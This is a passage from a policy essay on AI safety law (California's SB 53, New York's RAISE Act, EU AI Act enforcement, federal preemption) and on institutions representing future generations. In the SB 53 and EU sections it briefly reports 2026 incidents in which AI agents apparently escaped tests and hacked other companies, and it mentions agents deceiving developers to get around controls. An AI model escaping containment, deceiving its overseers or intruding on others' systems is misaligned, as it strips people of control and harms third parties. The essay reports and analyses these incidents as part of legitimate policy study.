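The evidence was still incomplete, so Bommasani and colleagues recommended laws that would produce more of it. Companies would publish their safety practices, outsiders would check them, employees could report dangers without losing their jobs, and the state would collect reports of incidents. The group cited tobacco companies, which knew smoking was harmful long before they admitted it, to show why governments should not depend on what an industry chooses to disclose. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely can still support these measures,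 since the information would help settle how likely one is.

Wiener had already introduced a modest new bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he added duties based on the group's recommendations.

### What SB 53 gave up

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the new bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. The table compares the two bills.

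| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and operators of computing clusters | Developers of models that take over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Safety measures before training, and a risk assessment before release | A published safety framework that the developer must follow, a public report on each new model, and incident reports |
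| Ban on unsafe releases | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Liability | For harm or imminent danger from a model | For missing or false information, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who report breaches to state officials | Employees whose job involves serious safety risks, who also get an anonymous channel inside large companies |
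| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | The existing emergency services office and the attorney general |
| Supporters | Hinton, Bengio and AI safety groups | Anthropic, unions, children's groups and AI safety groups |
| Opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta and CalChamber | Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, while CalChamber and TechNet demanded changes |

SB 1047 would have let California punish a developer for building a dangerous model, whereas SB 53 lets it punish a developer for hiding the danger or breaking its own published rules. A company that honestly describes weak precautions complies with SB 53. Fines could also have been much larger under SB 1047. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing power could have faced a $20 million fine for a first offence.

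Several of these losses came in the last weeks before the vote. To reduce opposition, legislators removed compulsory audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so this law does not protect an outside tester who reports the dangers a company hired them to look for. The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the state's technology department will recommend changes each year, and the legislature will decide whether to pass them.

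Legislators departed from the experts' advice on at least two points. The working group had stressed independent checks on companies' claims and had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small firms can build powerful models.

Another late change narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model, or having one stolen, now counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, nobody reported any injuries. SB 53 would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The law therefore lets developers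 leave many near misses unreported, even though these are often the best warning of a disaster.

SB 53 is stronger on what happens inside a company before release. Large developers must regularly send the emergency services office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This matters because, if AI systems begin to build their successors, the greatest danger may come from an unreleased model. The office must also give the legislature an anonymised summary of critical incidents every year from January 2027, so the first is not yet public.

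The final Senate vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it as good for both innovation and safety. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety.

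### The companies' objections

CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association set out their remaining complaints in a joint letter, quoted at length in the Assembly committee's analysis. They argued that the bill should cover dangerous models whoever makes them, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Anthropic replied in its own letter that smaller companies are less likely to build such models and should not be burdened unnecessarily. The industry groups' argument is stronger in principle, and the working group agreed with them. But including small firms would have given the bill many new opponents, and legislators have more sympathy for start-ups than for large technology companies.

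The groups also feared that hackers or foreign governments could steal companies' risk assessments from the state. The law exempts the assessments from public records requests, limits which officials can see them and lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. This reduces the risk of theft, but the emergency services office must still protect files that foreign spies would want.

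The companies said that the law already protected whistleblowers who report illegal acts. The working group answered that releasing a model in breach of the developer's own safety policy may be dangerous without being illegal, so an employee who reports it may have no protection.

Finally, they called a $1 million fine excessive for a possible paperwork error, and wanted at least 60 days to correct mistakes before facing a penalty. They also thought 15 days was too short to investigate an incident. But legislators had already exempted reasonable statements made in good faith, and a developer can amend its incident report when it learns more. The maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so it is more likely to be too small to deter anyone than to ruin an honest company.

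Anthropic's support mattered because it broke the industry's unity. The company wrote that it and other leading developers already followed most of the practices in the bill, but that without a law competition might tempt them to cut back. It preferred federal rules but said that powerful AI would advance before there was "consensus in Washington". Its support was partly self-interested, since the law held its rivals to the same practices. That does not make its argument about competition wrong, and this argument is the one most likely to persuade other companies that already take precautions.

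### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had enacted SB 53. The New York bill was stricter. It would have required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

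A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to change it through a second law, called a chapter amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul did this in December 2025 to bring the Act close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on unsafe releases, limited the Act to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They kept the 72-hour deadline and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

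Both states therefore ended up with disclosure, incident reports and small fines, although legislators in both had voted for much more. The first state to act can make it easier for others to pass similar laws but harder to pass stricter ones. Hochul could point to a law that developers already had to obey in California, which made it hard for companies to call similar duties unworkable. But companies could also cite that law to argue that anything stricter was excessive.

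### The European route

Experts in Europe had an advantage because legislators were already considering a large AI law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate AI in particular uses, such as hiring and medical devices. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for developers of the general-purpose models behind such products. France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 for company codes of conduct instead, but the EU kept the duties binding in the Act it adopted in 2024.

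The Act's chapter on general-purpose models requires every provider to document its models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are among the most powerful, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The threshold is a tenth of California's, so the Act can cover more models.

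The Act left the details to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts, including Bengio, to chair the drafting, and they took comments from hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups before publishing the code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. Unlike the Dutch company code of 1997, the European code did not take the place of a law.

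According to the European Commission, most providers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Commission officials spent the year from August 2025 talking to the signatories about compliance, before the Commission had any power to impose fines.

The European Commission's powers over AI providers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test models and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission can also restrict sales of a model in the EU and fine a company just for refusing to provide information (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models,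 block market access*).

The AI Office needs enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The powers have survived a political retreat on other parts of the Act. The EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but it left the enforcement date for general-purpose models unchanged.

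The first test concerns the escapes of 2026. By mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal proceedings could open that month (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not yet fined either company.

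The Commission may find that the Act does not apply to the case. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers models in testing, even when they break into other people's computers. If they are right, Europe has strong powers over models on sale but weak ones over models still in the laboratory, where experts expect some of the worst accidents. California's law has much smaller fines but explicitly covers internal use. Reformers could write the next law to combine Europe's inspection powers with California's coverage of models before release.

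### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government can override state laws on AI, and opponents of regulation, too, have tried to use must-pass bills for this purpose. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of that year's main budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of the ban tried again through the annual defence bill and failed in December.

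President Trump then acted alone, using an executive order on 11 December 2025 to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to threaten some states' broadband funding. California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

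An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override a state law, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has made this argument against each federal attempt to block state AI laws since the order. Trump's warning does not seem to have deterred states, which were increasingly passing AI rules six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

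The more serious threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act is a compromise in Congress. In June 2026, House members from both parties proposed a national framework that would override state laws for three years (Kelley (2026), *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The override would apply to laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Rules on how children use chatbots might survive because they concern the use of AI, but laws on catastrophic risk mostly regulate developers. Legislators could therefore suspend the state laws that experts worked for while keeping the ones that voters care about most.

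Congress had not overridden the states' AI laws by early December 2026. Democrats will control both houses from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mixture of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Experts would gain from a standard that applied California's duties nationwide, but would lose from a weaker one that blocked the states from doing more. Under SB 53, California can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own incident reports if the rule is at least as strict. A federal law could likewise make room for state rules by setting a minimum that states may exceed.

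### The White House accord

The Trump administration's approach relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies agreed to independent audits and to controls that stop AI from accessing systems without permission, and Trump planned a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

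The accord originally had no deadlines. A government task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, began work in October and told the companies to report incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December it agreed on deadlines with them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

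The accord is better than SB 53 on audits. California's legislators dropped compulsory audits that would have begun in 2030, while the six companies promised to hire auditors within about three months. A promise is easier to win than a law because a company can sign it without fearing a lawsuit and abandon it if circumstances change. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed, and neither have the Chinese developers. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to offend a client.

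Many experts doubt that governments can do much better. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists in early 2025 to judge 11 kinds of measure over three rounds. The specialists rated voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and compulsory audits, compulsory standards and government restrictions as the least. They were judging how feasible each measure was as well as how desirable, so the results do not show that voluntary standards work better than compulsory ones once a government has adopted both. California passed a compulsory disclosure law only months later, though the experts were right that it would not include audits.

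A law can make a company's voluntary promise enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If a company wrote the accord's audit into its framework, the state could fine it for skipping the audit. The company could later remove the audit, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Reformers who cannot get a legislature to pass a duty could instead ask companies to add it to their frameworks, where it would be harder to drop quietly.

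### How far the experts led

Campaigners for SB 1047 presented it as a popular cause rather than one for experts. After the veto, Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, published a statement titled *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). Polls show broad support for regulating AI. Feelings about the technology itself were more evenly divided in a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians cited by the working group, with 48% worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% optimistic or excited.

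Public support was not enough to save SB 1047, and there is little sign that voters punished Governor Newsom for the veto. In the 30 days before it, he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills on what his veto message called "specific, known risks". The message mentions deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and threats to jobs. Legislators can find such subjects by listening to voters, but they are much less likely to think of protecting model files from theft or reporting on models that no customer has used. Specialists put those duties into SB 1047 and SB 53.

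The experts had allies with other concerns. Supporters of SB 53 included the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which work on extinction risk, as well as California's union federation, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Support from these other groups allowed legislators to back the bill without having to say that they feared extinction.

The Senate passed both bills by similar margins, 30 to 9 and 29 to 8, so greater support among legislators does not explain why only the second became law. By 2025 the working group had met the governor's condition, a leading developer had endorsed the bill and the duties were far lighter. These changes came together, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Public approval probably made a yes vote politically safe in both years. But when companies objected to compulsory audits in the last weeks before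 the vote on SB 53, too few voters were following the bill to punish legislators for removing the audit requirement.

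## Giving future generations a representative

The AI laws in California and Europe cover only one technology. A much broader reform gives future generations a representative whenever a government makes decisions that will affect them. The representative may be a commissioner or ombudsman, a committee of legislators or, in the most ambitious version, a whole chamber of parliament. Supporters hope the representative would also notice dangers that no existing law covers.

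*Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of six countries, including the United States, India and Brazil, in which more than 75% of respondents supported institutions to represent future generations. As with AI, people may support the idea without basing their vote on it.

### Four proposals

John and MacAskill, whose account of short-termism opened this subject, propose four institutions to counter it.

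The first is a set of research institutes inside government. They would publish regular reports on long-term trends, summarise existing research for legislators, estimate the effects of policies and look for problems that get little attention in elections. John and MacAskill want the institutes to choose their own subjects, and suggest that professional associations, rather than politicians, could select the researchers. Their main American example is the defunct Office of Technology Assessment, whose reports 91% of congressional staff rated useful or very useful in 1990.

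The second is the posterity impact statement, modeled on the environmental studies that many governments require before they approve a project. Anyone proposing a law with significant effects beyond the next two to four years would have to publish an estimate of those effects. A weak version would rely on embarrassment to deter harmful proposals, while a strong version would make legislators pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. John and MacAskill want the statements to give future harm full weight, however distant. If officials instead discounted the future by 3% a year, 1,000 deaths a century from now would count as only about 52 deaths today.

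The third is a futures assembly, a permanent citizens' assembly that would advise the government on behalf of future people. It would have 50 to 250 members, picked by lot, who would serve full-time for about two years on a salary like a legislator's. No government has tried this. The nearest precedent is Ireland's temporary assembly of 2016, whose deliberations led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion.

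The last is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations, whose approval every law would need. Its members would also be picked by lot, some of them from among experts. Their pensions would depend on how things turned out decades later, judged either against agreed targets or by the members then sitting. Those later members would know that their own successors would judge them.

John and MacAskill think that governments could adopt the first three immediately, and that the upper house is a project for the coming decades and centuries. This seems too hopeful about the second and third. A small group of experts could now win a research institute, like Britain's AI institute, and a modest kind of impact statement. In *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) suggest requiring the British government to describe the long-term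 risks of each bill in the explanatory notes that it already publishes. Insurance premiums for legislators would be harder to win, because the legislators themselves would have to approve them.

A one-off advisory assembly is also possible, but a permanent one would be expensive. Paying 100 members £90,000 each would cost £9 million a year, more than five times the budget of the Welsh commissioner for future generations. The upper house would need a new constitution and has no chance without strong public demand.

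### Four bodies and what happened to them

Several countries have already given future generations some kind of representative. The table compares the four best-known bodies.

| Body | Origin | Main powers | Budget | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Bill by Yosef Lapid and five other legislators, 2001 | Seeing every bill, demanding information and giving opinions | A separate line in parliament's budget | Ended in 2006 after one term |
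| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Campaign by civil society groups, with support across the parties | Investigating complaints, going to court and acting to stop environmental damage | Cut heavily after 2011 | Reduced to a deputy in a general ombudsman's office |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Members of parliament from all parties, 1993 | Research, advice and replies to government reports | Part of parliament | Still active |
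| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Welsh government law, 2015 | Advice, and reviews that public bodies must answer | About £1.6 million a year | Still active |

The bill to create Israel's commission had six sponsors, all from Shinui, a small secular party that Lapid led. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed it in March 2001. The commissioner, the former judge Shlomo Shoham, could comment on any bill or regulation in twelve areas, from health to technology, and could demand documents from ministries and state companies. According to a paper by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations (2016), which appeared online a decade after the commission closed, Shoham sat on the committee that designed a compulsory pension law after a crisis in the pension funds. This is probably the commission's clearest effect on a decision, though other committee members share the credit.

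The law gave the Israeli commissioner no power to veto or suspend legislation, though many accounts say it did. It only required committee chairs to invite the commissioner and allow reasonable time to prepare an opinion, and in the Hebrew text the Knesset passed in 2001, the chair decides what is reasonable. The threat of delay still had some force. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), Shoham recalled using it rarely and behind the scenes, because it risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". When Shoham's five-year term ended, the Knesset appointed no successor. Members complained about the cost and interference in their work. The commission had also lost its sponsors, since Shinui won no seats in the 2006 election.

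Hungary's ombudsman was much stronger. The environmental group Védegylet (Protect the Future) campaigned for the post, and in 2008 parliament elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp to it. The ombudsman protected the constitutional right to a healthy environment, could demand an end to activities that damaged it, and could rely on the police for support. Jones and colleagues say the office handled more than 200 substantive cases a year, many of them successfully, but they don't identify any decision it reversed. They think it spent too much effort on individual complaints. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won power in 2010 and wrote a new constitution that merged Hungary's four ombudsmen into one office and reduced the ombudsman for future generations to a deputy with far weaker powers.

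Jones and colleagues conclude from Israel and Hungary that politicians quickly get rid of bodies with too much power, and John and MacAskill give the same reason for starting with modest reforms. The lesson may be right, but these two cases are weak evidence for it. The Israeli commissioner had little formal power, so members of the Knesset seem to have resented even a persistent adviser. In Hungary, Fidesz was weakening many independent institutions at once, and the other three ombudsmen also lost their separate offices, so a weaker environmental ombudsman might not have survived either.

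Finland's committee has lasted longest. It has 17 members of parliament, divided among the parties in proportion to their seats. Every four years the government sends parliament a report on the country's future, and the committee writes the reply. It can't block or delay anything. The government has tended to adopt what the committee writes, according to Jones and colleagues, but it is hard to show that a particular decision would have gone differently without it. The committee has met little resistance, probably because legislators do not feel threatened by a committee of their own colleagues. It also had the support of all the parties from the start, and Finland already had an established community of researchers who studied the future.

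### Wales and the motorway

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 is the most ambitious law of this kind now in force. Jane Davidson, a former Welsh minister, was one of its original proponents, and a public consultation called "The Wales We Want" helped shape it. The Act sets seven goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales, and requires public bodies to consider the long term when they pursue them. It also created the commissioner, who promotes the Act and can review how a public body is applying it. That body must provide evidence and publish a reply to the commissioner's recommendations. It can reject them if it explains why, although Jones and colleagues describe them as binding.

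Admirers of the Act most often cite the Welsh government's decision in June 2019 to drop a planned £1.4 billion relief road for the M4 near Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had attacked the plan as "a short-term, 20th century solution" that did not fit the Act, as the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019) recalled after the decision. Averchenkova and colleagues credit Howe with a key role and report that the first minister, Mark Drakeford, publicly described the Act as instrumental.

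Drakeford gave other reasons at the time. The cabinet had decided in April that Wales could not afford the road, and damage to the Gwent Levels, a wildlife habitat, also counted against it (BBC News, 2019). The inspector who led the public inquiry had backed the scheme. Welsh ministers had shelved the road twice before, according to BBC News' *M4 relief road*, and this time they did so after spending at least £44 million on the inquiry and other preparations. The commissioner probably made the decision easier to defend, but ministers might have rejected the road anyway because of its cost.

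The commissioner has had more success with smaller requests. In 2025 the second commissioner, Derek Walker, made 50 recommendations, and about nine in ten of the public bodies covered by the Act responded. By July 2026 they had adopted 22% of the recommendations and accepted another 30%, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* (2026). These figures come from the commissioner's own office, and some bodies might have done these things anyway.

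In March 2026 the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, published *Fit for the Future?*, the most thorough review of the Act so far. It describes good practice in some places but slow and uneven progress overall. Commissioners had used their power of review only twice in ten years, partly because reviews are expensive and the Welsh government controls the money. An economist told the committee that the commissioner's office had £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

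The committee wants the Senedd to take over appointing and funding the commissioner, and has asked the next government to consider letting commissioners take public bodies to court. Plaid Cymru promised in its 2026 manifesto to review the Act. All parties have recommended a review, which gives the commissioner some protection from the party politics that ended the Hungarian office. But a review could also weaken the post.

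### The British bill

A similar law for the whole United Kingdom grew out of academic work on existential risk. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan recommended an All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, and Jones then helped to set up the group, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge supported. Such groups are informal and have no power over legislation. Members of both houses and several parties join them to discuss a subject, question ministers and hear from charities and researchers.

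The group supported a bill that Lord Bird, a co-founder of the magazine *The Big Issue*, introduced in the House of Lords. The 2020 version covered every change in public spending or policy, even a council's change to a bus route. Before making a change, a public body would have had to publish an assessment of the change's effects on future generations at least 25 years ahead, with a plan for reducing any harm, or explain why no assessment was needed.

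The bill never became law. Private members' bills, which ministers do not sponsor, seldom pass unless the government gives them time, and this one would have created work for every department. But the campaign did give legislators from different parties a group where they could hear about extreme risks from people who studied them. Experts can start such a group without the government's permission, so it is a sensible first step even when they can't get the law they want.

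### The United Nations and the European Union

In September 2024, the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations at a summit in New York. It is not legally binding. Governments agreed to review progress in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028, so they have no early deadline. The results Averchenkova and colleagues describe are small and local. For example, a county in California has endorsed the declaration and plans to appoint a representative for future generations.

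In 2024 the European Union made one of its commissioners, Glenn Micallef, responsible for fairness between generations, along with youth, culture and sport. Because the European Commission proposes EU laws, he can argue for future people before a proposal is finished, a stage at which most representatives of future generations have no access. But he also shares responsibility for the Commission's decisions, so he cannot criticise them as freely as an independent ombudsman could. In April 2026 the campaign group The Good Lobby (2026) observed that the subject was rising on the EU's agenda, though that is still far from changing a law.

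Even a binding law doesn't guarantee that anyone will be appointed. After a citizens' petition, the Balearic Islands in Spain passed a law in 2023 requiring a commission for future generations. The government had not set it up when Averchenkova and colleagues were writing.

### Who would hold the representative to account

Jess Riedel, a physicist, has used public choice theory to criticise proposals like John and MacAskill's. The theory applies economics to politics and assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as people do in business. On that assumption, a government can't make officials serve future people just by telling them to. Future people cannot reappoint or dismiss a commissioner, while ministers, parties and lobby groups can greatly help or harm a commissioner's career, so the commissioner has more reason to please them. Because future people cannot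 disagree, an official who claims to speak for them can also present almost any policy as being for their benefit.

John and MacAskill anticipate part of this problem. The members of their upper house are picked by lot, so they do not need donors or voters, and their delayed pensions are meant to reward foresight. But the pensions would hardly work for extinction risks. Suppose a house ignores a danger that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of striking each year. There is a 97% chance that it will not have struck after thirty years, in which case the members collect their pensions in full. If it does strike, there may be nobody left to reduce the pensions.

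Mistaken long-term forecasts can also do harm. In the 1970s many experts expected world oil production to peak by the 1990s. A powerful office for future generations might have made the country stockpile oil at great expense, and new extraction methods would have made the stockpile pointless. This is an argument for letting such bodies publish forecasts before they have any power to act on them.

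### Paperwork, lawsuits and a focused agency

Critics of posterity impact statements say the duty is too broad. If every department has to consider the distant future in everything it does, they argue, officials will write boilerplate, and opponents of a project will sue over whatever it leaves out. This has often happened under the US National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. Agencies write longer studies because they expect to be sued. A statement about effects centuries away would be even easier to attack, since it can never be complete.

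These critics would rather give one agency a specific task. If an office has to improve the detection of new pathogens, its head can be replaced for failing to do so. If a statement on posterity is necessary, they would have an agency assess it and keep the courts out, because a government can dismiss an official for being unreasonable but not a judge.

Experience in Wales supports the complaint about paperwork. Local boards there have to assess well-being and write a new plan every five years. The Vale of Glamorgan Council told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that the preparation takes up nearly half of each cycle, and Denbighshire expected its assessments to be repetitive because so little changes in five years. The Auditor General for Wales had found cases where public bodies gave the Act little or no explicit thought. The Caerphilly Observer reported that Mick Antoniw,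 a former chief legal adviser to the Welsh government, warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise".

There have been few such lawsuits. Nobody has successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision, although people have tried, including against planning decisions on fast-food outlets. Welsh ministers deliberately gave citizens no rights they could enforce under it. If the Senedd lets the commissioner go to court, one official will decide which cases to bring. That is much less likely to stop ordinary work than giving everyone a right to sue.

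A broad duty can also help officials who already wanted to act. One person who had worked in an office for future generations told Averchenkova and colleagues about "frustrated champions" in public bodies, who could point to the law when their managers resisted a better idea. In one case, when a public body moved to new offices, its head of buildings bought recycled furniture, and carpets from a social enterprise that spent its profits on carpeting poor families' homes. These purchases were worthwhile but unrelated to preventing a catastrophe.

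### Whether these bodies deal with extinction

Jones and colleagues looked for references to existential risk in the work of six institutions and found almost none. The closest was in the notes accompanying Israel's law, which mentioned possible harm from genetic engineering and other new technologies. Jones and colleagues also thought the methods Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures uses to look for unlikely but severe events could cover existential risks.

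The commissioners' own publications largely bear this out. In its paper, the Knesset Commission for Future Generations argued that Israel needed such a body especially because it faced questions about its "very survival", meaning the country's survival. The projects it listed were about water, beaches, air pollution, road tunnels, planning, research policy and pensions. In the July 2026 briefing for the new Welsh government, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales set out five missions: putting the Act into practice, climate and nature, health, culture and the Welsh language, and the economy. AI appears under the economy mission, but extinction, pandemics and nuclear war do not appear anywhere in the briefing.

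Some of the Welsh work would be useful in a disaster. Fifteen councils have accepted that they need plans to keep food available, and all 13 local boards are assessing risks from climate change. The gap exists mainly because these bodies grew out of environmental policy, and their laws refer to sustainable development or a healthy environment. Commissioners who need public support also have good reason to talk about food, housing and jobs, which people care about now. The Welsh commissioner could do little about nuclear weapons in any case, because Wales has no control over defence.

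Experts who want a representative to work on extinction risk therefore have to get it written into the mandate. Jones and colleagues recommend an explicit duty to consider existential risks from new technology. Wales offers an easy way to try this. Its ministers must publish a report on future trends within a year of each election, and the commissioner's staff help to prepare it. The next report is due by May 2027. Reformers could ask for a chapter on global catastrophic risks, then use the review of the Act to make that chapter compulsory.

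## Getting the reform adopted: sponsors, timing and drafting

To get a chapter on catastrophic risks into the next Welsh report on future trends, experts have to persuade a handful of officials before May 2027. Changing a statute involves more people, but it also starts with finding out who can make the decision and when.

### One sentence through Congress

The 2022 US law on catastrophic risks sets no deadline for the government's plan to help survivors. If a few experts wanted Congress to add one, the amendment would be a single sentence, but getting it passed would take most of the work that a longer bill requires.

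The experts first have to find the congressional committees with authority over the subject. The Senate's homeland security committee handled the original Act. In the House, two committees could claim the amendment, because one oversees disaster relief and the other oversees the Department of Homeland Security. Any member can introduce the amendment, but the chairs of these committees can block it by not taking it up. In Britain, where the government controls most of Parliament's time, the right person to approach is usually a minister or an official who advises one.

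Next they need to meet the staff member who covers emergency planning for the committee. Legislators vote on far more subjects than they can study, so their staff read the evidence, draft text and recommend what to support. The experts should end the meeting by asking for something the committee can do, such as "please give FEMA two years to write this annex", because "please take extinction seriously" is too vague to act on.

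The experts should draft the sentence they want in the law and say which section it would change. Congress's lawyers will rewrite it, but a draft lets a sponsor see what the reform would do. The experts should also bring a cost estimate. Ten officials working on the annex for a year at $200,000 each, including overheads, would cost $2 million. The Congressional Budget Office normally makes its estimate after a committee approves a bill, but a sponsor will face questions about money long before then.

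The proposal then needs a sponsor from each party, preferably both senior on the committee, so that one will still be in the majority if control of the chamber changes. The sponsors can support it for different reasons. A senator from a hurricane-prone state may want better emergency planning, while a colleague worries about nuclear war.

A sentence this small will rarely get a vote of its own, so its sponsors need to attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. The armed services committees usually write the annual defence bill in late spring or summer, and an expert who first calls in October often has to wait for the next year's bill. Legislators propose hundreds of amendments to the bill, and their leaders bundle the uncontroversial ones into packages that pass with little debate. One objection from the chair of another committee can keep a clause out. Requests for money follow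 a different calendar. Appropriations subcommittees collect members' requests in spring, and British departments bid to the Treasury before each spending review.

The department that would have to write the annex has no vote, but its objection gives a cautious legislator a reason to drop the clause. The experts should ask its officials early what they would need, which might be a longer deadline or more staff. The White House budget office clears departments' formal comments on bills, so the department's objection may originate there.

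Finally, the experts and sponsors should agree in advance on which clauses they can give up. Negotiators may offer a choice hours before they finish the text, and someone who has not ranked the clauses may save the wrong one. In this example the deadline is essential, a public version would be useful, and the form of the exercise hardly matters. In 2022 the annex stayed in the bill but lost its deadline.

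### Preparing a proposal before the crisis

Even a well-drafted clause can go unadopted for years until someone in power wants it. The political scientist John Kingdon published the standard account of such delays, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, in 1984. His research included 23 case studies and 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979 with people who worked on federal health and transport policy, according to SuperSummary's guide to the book.

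Kingdon described three streams that run largely separately. In the problem stream, people in government notice that something is wrong, often because of a disaster or a new statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. In the politics stream, elections and shifts in public mood change what leaders are willing to do. Major reform becomes possible in a policy window, a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide.

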